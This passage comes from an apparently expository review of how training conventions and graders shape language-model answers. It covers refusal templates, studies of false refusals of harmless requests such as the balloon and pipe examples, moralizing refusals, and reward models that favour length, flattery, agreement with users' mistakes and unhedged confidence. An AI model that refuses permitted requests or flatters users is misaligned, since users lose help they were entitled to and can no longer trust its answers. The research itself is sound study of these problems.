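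The commenter on thezvi's post proposed a different form, in which the model separates facts from values and then draws conclusions that depend on what the user cares about. For the car ban, the model would first report what happened to air quality, trade and access in towns that tried one. It would then explain which choice makes sense for someone who cares most about clean air, and which for someone who cares most about access by car. The answer could meet OpenAI's standard because the model would still not state a political opinion as its own. For a question about the moon landing, the facts alone would settle the answer.

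## Effects on refusals

A convention about refusals can shape how a model declines requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A refusal withholds what the user asked for, while an answer that lists both sides and leaves the decision to the user still gives some information.

### The parts of a refusal

People rarely refuse a request with a plain "no". Linguists explain this with the concept of face, the self-image that a person presents to others. A refusal threatens the other person's face because it rejects what they hoped for and blocks what they planned, so speakers soften it with apologies, hedges, explanations and alternatives. The researchers behind *You Shouldn't Have Asked* applied this theory to language models and built a coding scheme with three layers:

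| Layer | Labels |
|---|---|
| Action | Full compliance, partial compliance, non-compliance |
| Reason for refusing | None, inability, the model's own rules, ethics |
| Form | Explicit or implicit, plus any of 11 optional moves, such as apologizing, hedging, criticizing the request or offering other help |

The action label depends on what the answer does, so an answer that announces a refusal but then gives the requested text is labeled as compliance.

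The researchers sent 200 harmful requests in 14 categories to 16 models, counting twice the four that ran both with and without a reasoning trace. GPT-5.5 coded the answers. On a sample of 100 that two people had also coded, its codes agreed closely with theirs on the reasons for refusing (kappa 0.86) but less closely on whether the model had supplied an alternative (0.61).

About 77% of the answers were refusals in the model's own words. In 70% of these refusals, the model gave an ethical reason, calling the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules, and 1% cited something the model couldn't do. The stated reason affects who seems responsible. When the model says "My guidelines don't allow this," it attributes the limit to the company, but when it says "this would be unethical," it judges the request and, by implication, the person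 who made it.

Nine in ten refusals were explicit. None of the 2,461 contained a hedge on the refusal itself, such as "I don't think I can do this". The researchers contrast this with the softer refusals linguists have found among people. But they did not collect human refusals of the same requests, and someone asked to help with a violent crime would probably not hedge either.

The optional moves varied a great deal between models:

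| Share of each model's refusals | No reason | Apology | Criticism of the request | Offer of other help | Other help supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 0% | 78% | 56% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% |
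| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0% | 11% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% |

When GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, 72% of its refusals were the same stock sentence, an apology and a statement that it couldn't assist. Most newer models write a longer refusal that explains what is wrong with the request and suggests an alternative.

### Less apology, more judgment

Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate for both companies' models had fallen to between 0% and 4%. The trend was not industry-wide, since the two Llama 3.1 models, among the older ones in the study, never apologized, while Qwen3-32B apologized in most of its refusals. The researchers don't know whether the companies removed the apologies on purpose or the apologies disappeared as a side effect of other training.

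Expressions of sympathy did not consistently replace the apologies. OpenAI's models began to criticize the request far more often, while Anthropic's had done so from the start of the period.

In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) used a linguistic framework for analyzing evaluation and found a similar moral tone in chatbot refusals. They begin apologetically, then treat the request as a more serious moral matter by advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Refusals from the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly omit the apologetic opening but keep the moral evaluation.

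When the subject was suicide or self-harm, models apologized and expressed concern more than they did on other subjects, but around 40% of their refusals still presented the user's request or intention as wrong. British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude toward people who harm themselves, many of whom already feel ashamed. A model trained on one refusal template for every kind of harm may give a person in distress the same rebuke as someone who wants to build a weapon.

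Expressions of concern can also carry a judgment. Some models responded to requests for help with violence or sexual abuse by suggesting that the user seek treatment. A coder would label this empathy, but it also implies that the user is ill or dangerous.

### Redesigning the refusal

OpenAI has tried to change the genre itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method it used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intention and then either answer in full or refuse. This works poorly when the intention is unclear, or when a general answer would be safe and a detailed one would not.

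The new example answers take one of three forms. A model answers harmless requests directly. If only the details would be dangerous, it gives general guidance without them, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. If even general guidance would be unsafe, it declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Like the Llama 2 guideline, this last form prescribes a series of steps, but it requires a refusal statement and makes alternatives a standard part of the answer.

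In the next stage of training, one reward model scores the safety of an answer (s) and another scores its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it serves the user's wider interests, for example through a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives. With invented scores, three answers to a dangerous request might compare like this:

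| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal statement alone | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal statement, reason and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A bare refusal is safe but receives almost no reward, so training favors refusals that include an explanation and offer other help. For example, when a user asked for technical details about igniting fireworks, GPT-5 declined, explained that the details could enable harm, referred the user to professional safety standards, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

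Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two otherwise matching models, one trained to refuse in the old way and the other trained with safe completions. On about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intention was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful for harmless requests and much more helpful for malicious ones, where the gain was over a point on a four-point scale.

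That last gain partly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score but can give a 3 to a refusal with concrete alternatives. A model that had learned only to add alternatives would therefore score higher. In separate comparisons, human reviewers also preferred the new style. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older style more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the older style.

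The experiment changed more than the form of refusals. The reward also depended on how dangerous an answer was, and the example answers included general guidance where the older model would have refused. OpenAI had meanwhile rewritten its policy on illicit behavior so that the test was whether an answer would materially help someone cause harm, instead of whether the request sought advice on wrongdoing. The results therefore support the redesign as a whole, but they don't show what the added moves contributed.

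*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research, beyond OpenAI's, on refusals that include explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method aims to change what the model writes when it refuses, without changing whether it refuses.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A false refusal often happens because a harmless request shares a word with a harmful one. For example, "Where can I shoot a good photo?" shares the verb "shoot" with questions about guns. Researchers measure these mistakes with sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, the first set made for this purpose, contains 250 such requests.

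Recent models still differ widely in how often they refuse scientific requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research, in groups of three that set the same task for proteins with different levels of biological risk. The share of requests each model refused outright ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of these refusals were justified, since a developer may reasonably want caution with the riskiest proteins. But models that refused more often were not necessarily better at distinguishing the risk levels. Grok 4.20 did this best, although it ranked seventh in how often it refused.

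Anthropic's models refused especially often, and 99.8% of their outright refusals fell into one category, safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that the models gave a few standard refusals that depend on how users access them, rather than reasoning case by case. If so, a filter or a system prompt may have caused these refusals, rather than the training examples.

### Taking the refusal apart

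Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, came close to isolating the effect of a template, which would require changing only the form of the training answers. They split refusals into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They then trained models on either part alone or on both.

Every training set contained the same 1,024 ordinary requests and answers from Alpaca. Kim and Kim added 256 requests from an existing safety dataset, where most answers already consisted of a refusal statement followed by a rationale. Llama 3.3 70B put all 256 answers into this order and then produced the other versions, with instructions to keep the original wording where possible.

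For a request about counterfeiting money, the rationale is that counterfeiting is illegal and can lead to severe penalties. A "request-specific" version of the rationale always refers to the requested action by name. A "generic" version replaces the name with a phrase such as "this kind of behavior". Other versions of the refusal keep both the rationale and the refusal statement but move the statement to the middle or end.

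The researchers trained four base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested each version on the harmless requests of XSTest and a similar set called OKTest, and on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each answer complied. A good model would have high figures in the first two columns and low figures in the last two:

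| Safety answers used to train Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal statement in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Refusal statement at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
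| Generic rationale | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Request-specific rationale | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the refusal statement raised compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 39% to 71%, and naming the requested action raised it to 80%. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both refusal statements and rationales produced an apology and a statement that it couldn't provide information on anything potentially harmful, while the model trained on rationales alone gave simple steps.

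The other three base models followed the same pattern. Compliance on XSTest rose from 49% to 75% for Mistral, from 44% to 68% for Gemma and from 37% to 65% for Qwen. It also rose in larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

Length can't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the safety answers were about as short as refusal statements, and Llama still complied with 74% of the XSTest requests. When Llama was trained on both parts, adding "Let's think step by step" to the requests raised its compliance only from 39% to 41%.

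More safety examples made the refusal statement's effect stronger. When the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model trained on refusal statements alone went from complying with 48% of the XSTest requests to 16%. Compliance barely changed for the model trained on rationales alone (70%).

The effect also appears without fine-tuning. The researchers gave the Llama base model a prompt with five example answers, three of them replies to unsafe requests. The model complied with 52% of the XSTest requests when those three replies included both parts of the refusal, and with 81% when they included only the rationale.

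### How large is the effect?

The judge's rules probably make the effect look larger than it would seem to users. On harmless requests, an answer counted as a refusal if it contained any refusal, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it also gave the requested information. One answer about shooting a goal in football began by apologizing and saying that a language model has no physical abilities, then gave tips on technique. The researchers class this answer as false compliance, although a footballer could still use the tips.

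A model that has practised writing refusal statements is more likely to produce such mixed answers, so some of the difference between the versions may come from how answers begin rather than whether they help. With a more lenient judge, the measured compliance of the Llama model trained on rationales alone rose from 71% to 81% of the XSTest requests, but Kim and Kim don't report a lenient figure for the model trained on both parts. They found good agreement between the strict judge and human raters (a kappa of 0.81), but only checked answers from the model trained on rationales.

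The training data may contain false refusals too. In one safety example, the question is what happens if a fork is left in the microwave for five minutes. The version with both a refusal statement and an explanation first declines to give instructions for doing this, then explains that the metal can cause sparks or a fire. Without the refusal statement, the explanation is a good answer. Deleting refusal statements therefore turned some unnecessary refusals into helpful replies, and the paper doesn't report how many.

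These objections affect the size of the result more than its direction. One model did refuse the balloon question, and the other did give instructions. The steep decline with more refusal statements would also be hard to explain by the judge's rules alone.

### The cost on harmful requests

Rationales alone made the models slightly less safe on some tests. Llama's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. Mistral's rose from 1% to 4% on AdvBench and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. With request-specific rationales, Mistral answered harmless requests most often, but it also complied most often with harmful ones, at 6% and 8% on the two tests.

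With GPT-5.1 as judge, the models trained on rationales alone and those trained on both parts differed by at most three points on harmful requests, and neither kind was consistently safer. Four harder safety tests gave similar results. A developer might accept a few points less safety in a small model that has no dangerous knowledge, but not in one that could help with a biological weapon.

Even fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* that the model's internal activity still distinguishes these requests from harmless ones.

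### Why the opening matters

Moving the refusal statement from the beginning to the end of the safety answers raised Llama's XSTest compliance from 39% to 60%, although the sentences themselves did not change.

A likely reason is that "I'm sorry, but I can't" fits any request, so the model can begin this way before it has written anything about the request itself, and a refusal then follows naturally. A rationale such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" is harder to apply to a harmless request. A model that has learned anything about balloons should give a low probability to "blowing up a balloon is illegal." This would also explain why request-specific rationales worked better than generic ones.

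The models' probabilities fit this account. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of each response's first token, which is zero if the model is certain how to begin. On harmful requests, Llama's average was 0.04 after training on both refusal statements and rationales, and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. On XSTest's harmless requests, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84. Including the refusal statement made the model more certain of its first token even when refusing was a mistake.

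The researchers then blanked out the words of each request one at a time to see which affected this entropy most. They inspected 79 XSTest requests by hand. For the model trained on both parts, the influential words sounded risky in 61% of cases. For the model trained on rationales alone, they never did, and in 78 of the 79 cases they carried the meaning of the request.

All the main tests used greedy decoding, which makes such habits more visible than random sampling would.

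### Tying a refusal to a word

To test directly whether a refusal can attach to a word, Kim and Kim chose five that often occur in harmful requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained a separate model for each word. Only the roughly 51 safety examples whose requests contained that word had a refusal statement, and the rest had rationales alone. The researchers then tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word. These are the results for Llama:

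| Harmless requests with the word | No refusal statements in training | Refusal statements with this word | Refusal statements with another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drug" | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| "kill" | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| "money" | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| "steal" | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| "shoot" | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Compliance fell for the chosen word in all 20 cases, which covered five words in each of four base models. Some drops were small (the six-point drop for "kill" is only three requests), but a drop in every case is unlikely to be chance.

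Requests containing "money" are an exception to the researchers' conclusion that requests with the other words were largely unaffected. Llama's compliance with these requests fell from 60% to 42% whichever word the refusal statements accompanied, and by only six more points when that word was "money". In Gemma and Qwen, the effect spread more widely to other words. Refusal statements seem to become linked to particular words but also to make the model somewhat more inclined to refuse in general.

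### Fifteen ways to refuse

If repetition is the problem, varied wording should help. Kim and Kim replaced the original refusal statements with 15 they wrote in different styles, from formal to sympathetic. Llama's XSTest compliance rose from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% it reached with rationales alone.

Results from the other base models make the benefit less certain. Mistral improved from 49% to 63%, but its compliance with harmful AdvBench requests rose from 1% to 10%. Qwen gained six points on XSTest, and Gemma gained none.

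In genre analysis terms, the 15 versions vary the wording of a move but keep the move and its position. Every safety answer still opens by declining, so the model can learn the same habit from different sentences. Developers who want to weaken a template therefore can't rely on paraphrasing it.

### "Thank you for asking!"

In the last variation, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the rationales instead of a refusal statement. Llama's XSTest compliance fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with refusal statements. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model thanked the user, warned that plumbing can be dangerous and recommended a professional. The model trained on the rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty.

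The researchers call the opening neutral and conclude that a fixed template can cause false refusals even without language about safety. That conclusion depends on which training answers had the opening. They report adding it to all responses in the "Rationale-Only dataset", before "the original rationale". Only the 256 safety answers have a rationale, so the 1,024 Alpaca answers probably did not get the opening, although the researchers never say so outright.

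If so, the opening "Thank you for asking!" affected training even though its meaning was neutral. All the answers that began with it went on to explain a danger, and none of the ordinary answers began with it unless Alpaca happened to contain the phrase. Once the model had written it, a warning was by far the most likely continuation. If all 1,280 answers had begun this way, only 256 (20%) would have continued with a warning, and the opening would not have helped the model predict what came next.

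The experiment therefore suggests that a repeated opening causes refusals when it appears only in cautious answers, whatever the opening means. It probably doesn't show that any repeated opening would. A model can learn to treat a polite phrase as part of the refusal genre even if no person would read it as a refusal. Adding the same opening to the Alpaca answers would test this. If XSTest compliance then returned to about 71%, the refusals would be due to the opening's link with cautious answers, and if it stayed near 44%, they would be due to the fixed opening itself.

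The polite opening also did not improve safety. Llama's compliance with harmful requests on MaliciousInstruct fell slightly, from 6% to 4%, but Qwen's rose from 3% to 10%.

### A template without many false refusals

Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B complicates the case against refusal statements. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 77% of its refusals gave no reason, and most followed one short formula, "I can't fulfill that request," which its training must have made very likely. Yet when Kim and Kim tested the same model, it complied with 85% of XSTest's harmless requests, more than any of their own Llama versions did. It complied with only 7% of the harmful requests on AdvBench and 4% on MaliciousInstruct.

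A model can therefore use a rigid refusal template and still apply it to mostly the right requests. Meta has not published the full training data, so nobody outside the company can tell what made the difference. Meta may have trained the model on many harmless requests that sounded dangerous, each with a helpful answer. Such examples would teach it not to refuse just because a request contains "shoot" or "kill".

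## How graders reward the expected form

A model picks up conventions from preference training as well as from example answers. In preference training, it learns to write the kinds of answer that people, judge models or reward models prefer. If good answers often come in numbered steps, a grader can start to treat the steps as a sign of quality and reward them even when the answer is poor.

### A weaker answer that wins

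Researchers usually describe such comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner from the difference between two scores. Adding a style term separates the effect of form from the effect of quality:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + γz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers, z is the difference in style between them, and γ is how much that difference sways the graders. If the style feature is length,

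z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total makes a 20-token gap large when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, and negligible when they are 500 and 520.

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A explains it correctly in 100 tokens of plain prose and has a quality of 1.0. Answer B takes 300 tokens, with headings and bullet points, but leaves out the step of rinsing the kettle afterward, so its quality is 0.6. Then z = (100 − 300) / 400 = −0.5. If γ is 1.2, the probability that graders choose A is σ(0.4 − 0.6) = σ(−0.2), or about 45%. Graders who ignored length would choose A about 60% of the time.

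Training can magnify a 55% majority for the worse answer, B. An ordinary reward model has no separate style term, so it learns one score for each answer, and B's score is 0.2 higher than A's. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose B over A every time.

Reinforcement learning favors the higher-scoring answer less absolutely. In its usual form, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behavior. With β = 0.1, if B's reward is 0.2 higher than A's, the odds of B against A are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, it now writes B about 88% of the time when it writes one of the two.

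### People and GPT-4 judge readability

*Reformatted Alignment* compares the readability of answers from two copies of LLaMA-2-13B, one trained on original answers and one on reformatted answers, with both people and GPT-4 as judges. The questions came from Vicuna-Bench, chosen because it contains little maths or code, which let the judges concentrate on format. The paper reports that reformatting improved readability for all three general datasets, with the largest improvement, 18.7% in GPT-4's judgments, for Open-Platypus.

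Human graders declared more ties than GPT-4 did. The researchers suggest that the better structure led GPT-4 to focus on the surface, while people read more carefully and also considered the content and deeper structure. But GPT-4 had instructions to consider format and to treat a well-organized answer as better, so it may have just been following them. The human graders may also have noticed the formatting and thought it made little difference. Because the test avoided questions where a wrong result would stand out, it can't show whether either kind of grader would choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one.

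### Correcting for length and style

Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on two models' answers to the same request, ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to this model in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet tying for first on hard requests. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

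The site's operator, Arena, later also began correcting for emojis and tone, which lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

These corrections can remove too much. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and the votes alone can't separate the two effects. A style term could then penalize a model for reasoning that helped its users.

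AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, has a similar correction for length. Developers also correct reward models directly, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that a correction that appears to work can hide a new bias. The paper tested one published method on five reward models using AlpacaEval's requests. Across all requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four newest reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The second result matters more in practice because a developer has to choose among answers to the same request. AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate improved for two reward models and got worse for two.

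Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group of researchers, had more success with a different method in *One Bias After Another*. They found and removed a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponds to length. The average correlation among answers to the same request fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-corrected win rate improved for four of the five reward models.

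The newer reward models needed this correction partly because earlier attempts to remove length bias had gone too far. When Fein and colleagues made correct maths answers nearly three times as long, an older reward model chose them over wrong answers more often, but several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, chose them less often, sometimes picking a concise wrong answer instead.

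### Style against correctness

In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that solved far fewer maths problems, an extreme case of style outweighing correctness. People can make the same kind of mistake. In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and judge models rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares judge models' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and reports no correlation between them.

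In a more controlled test, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 15 versions of each of 600 scientific ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding grand claims or confident language. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw. When judge models scored a sound, plainly written idea and a weaker, persuasively written one, the sound idea got the higher score only 55.4% of the time.

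Style is the problem named in the title, but the judges probably also missed differences in substance. The researchers also compared the plain version of each idea with one that had added substance, one with flawed logic, and one that had lost its substance but kept a persuasive presentation. Across these comparisons, the judges gave the stronger version a higher score 50.4% of the time. Equal scores counted as failures, so this result isn't equivalent to guessing. Persuasive wording may explain some of the failures, but only one of the three kinds of comparison included it.

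Ji and colleagues then trained a second model to identify the style of each idea and warn the judges about it. The sound idea now beat the persuasive one 89.9% of the time. The judges also detected differences in substance far more often (75.9%), while the effect of style on their scores shrank by only about 11%. The warnings therefore probably did more than counteract a bias toward style, and may also have helped the judges detect hollow or flawed ideas.

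A grader can also favor one model's way of writing over another's, as the Llama judge in the SCAR experiments may have done. Fein and colleagues found some evidence of this when they measured how characteristic each answer was of each of ten language models. All five reward models favored some models' styles and penalized others'. The correlations between style and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

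### Lists, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which features graders overvalue by making pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The pair consisted of these two rewrites, so the model's own habits affected both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three judge models.

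The models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models differed from the majority more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. The judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it no more often than people did.

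Flattery in this test was mostly wording, such as praise for an insightful question. Agreeing with a user's mistake is more serious. Fein and colleagues had users suggest a wrong answer to questions that reward models could otherwise get right. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Some of these preferences can be traced to the data. All four reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues learned from the same collection of human choices. In a sample of this data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, a majority about as small as the one in the kettle example. Yet the trained reward models favored jargon much more than the people in the experiment did. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features of form as possible biases, including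 paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!"

### The price of a hedge

A hedge makes an answer less useful if the model can answer the question reliably, but more honest if it can't. A good reward model should therefore rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models follow this order by adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers.

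All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such rewards favors unhedged answers, whether or not the model can answer correctly.

The reward models had some of the information they needed to do better. After the researchers removed the direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to hedging, the models still preferred direct answers on questions where they could pick the correct answer, but they now preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

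Trying to fix one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as its answers got longer. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy.

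Confidence probably rose because hedges add length, so a penalty on length also penalizes hedging. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain, but it shows that the added confidence was unjustified. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had removed one bias without creating another. To show this, developers would have to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure other features of the results, such as confidence and agreement with users.

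Graders don't always push models toward confidence, as the increase in LLaVA-1.5-7B's hedging showed. The direction depends on what the grader rewards.

### How users grade refusals

Refusals do especially badly in users' votes. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and used a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as having no access to live data. Pasch also counted answers that began with a disclaimer but still attempted the task:

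| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an attempt | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer, then an attempt | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

The remaining votes were losses or ties. Answers with an ethical disclaimer did well overall partly because they sometimes competed with outright refusals.

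Users were a little more tolerant of ethical refusals when a moderation tool had flagged the request as potentially harmful. These refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% when the tool hadn't flagged the request. About 70% of ethical refusals were replies to unflagged requests, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Even on flagged requests, the win rate was low enough that a reward model trained only on these votes would learn to avoid refusing harmful requests too. Voters are judging refusals of their own requests, so their votes measure their own satisfaction and leave out anyone the answer might harm.

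The form of a refusal also mattered. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, while those one standard deviation more similar to the request had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Pasch suggests that longer refusals do better because they give reasons or alternatives. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), user studies also find that people generally prefer such refusals to bare denials. But longer answers of all kinds had a similar advantage, 7.9 points, so some of the benefit may come from a general preference for longer text.

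The study covers only users' votes, so it can't show whether judge models would penalize the same refusals as heavily. A judge model's ratings would depend partly on its instructions. For example, OpenAI's graders for safe completions can give a well-explained refusal a high reward.

### When the preference is earned

The best argument for rewarding the expected form is that it can help readers. Someone descaling a kettle can find the next step faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph. If the list helps readers, a reward model should prefer it, and removing that preference would make its judgments worse.

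The evidence for this defense is strongest for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward model scores conflicted with people's choices on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in structure, far less than on jargon. When only one answer in a training pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also trained the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always labeled worse. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 points on jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure. The models had already favored lists about as much as people did, so the training made them undervalue lists.

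However, agreement with people doesn't prove that a grader's preference is justified, because people may like the look of a list without learning more from it. The experiments on graders described here measured only which answer people chose. A better test would give readers the same content in both forms and measure how quickly they find a fact or how many mistakes they make following the instructions.

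Researchers can also test whether a grader's preference for structure depends on the task and on whether the answer is correct. Structure can decide between two equally correct answers, but a correct paragraph should still beat an incorrect list. The grader should also favor lists for instructions and prose for an argument whose steps build on one another. A grader that rewards lists for both is responding to the form itself, and a model trained on its choices will learn to put arguments into bullet points.

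## Whose conventions become the default

Answers with lists or a confident tone win comparisons because the people judging them prefer those features, or because a model has learned those people's preferences. People who went to school elsewhere, or who write in another language, might choose differently. When developers train a chatbot on one group's choices and release it worldwide, all its users get answers in the style that group prefers.

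### Who decides

Several groups shape the answers, and outsiders usually know more about their rules than about the people:

| Group | What they decide | What is public | What usually isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of formats | Which task types exist and which parts an answer needs | ReAlign's researchers released the formats they wrote | Whose emails and essays they had in mind |
| Policy writers | Rules on tone, balance and refusals | OpenAI's Model Spec and some of Anthropic's rules | How the companies turn rules into training examples |
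| Annotators who write answers | Wording, order and register | Outlines of some guidelines, such as Meta's for Llama 2 | Their countries, languages and schooling |
| Teacher models | Form and content of copied answers | Usually the model's name | Where the teacher got its habits |
| Raters | Which form wins | A few surveys | Who they are and what instructions they had |

A convention's origin is especially hard to see when the fine-tuning data comes from a teacher model. Developers who train a model on GPT-3.5's answers also pass on conventions that GPT-3.5 learned from OpenAI's annotators, even though none of those annotators worked on the new dataset.

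OpenAI described its annotators in unusual detail in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). But OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly because their rankings agreed with those of its researchers, so we can't infer from their nationalities whose taste the model learned.

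Outsourcing makes such details hard to obtain. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (Wangari and Vaidyanathan) describes a map of workers in 39 African countries who do AI training and other digital work for outside firms. Contracts often limit what these firms can say, and some did not fully comply with legal requests for data about workers.

The workforce can also change quickly. Techsoma reports that annotators in African countries face abrupt terminations and access restrictions that workers in Western markets do not. A survey of one model's annotators may therefore be a poor guide to the next model's.

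Even a list of workers' countries would leave out their professional backgrounds. Arends and Cleary examined more than 5,770 job postings by the recruiter Mindrift, with titles such as "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor". A professional editor in any country probably brings publishing standards to the work.

### Does good structure depend on the language?

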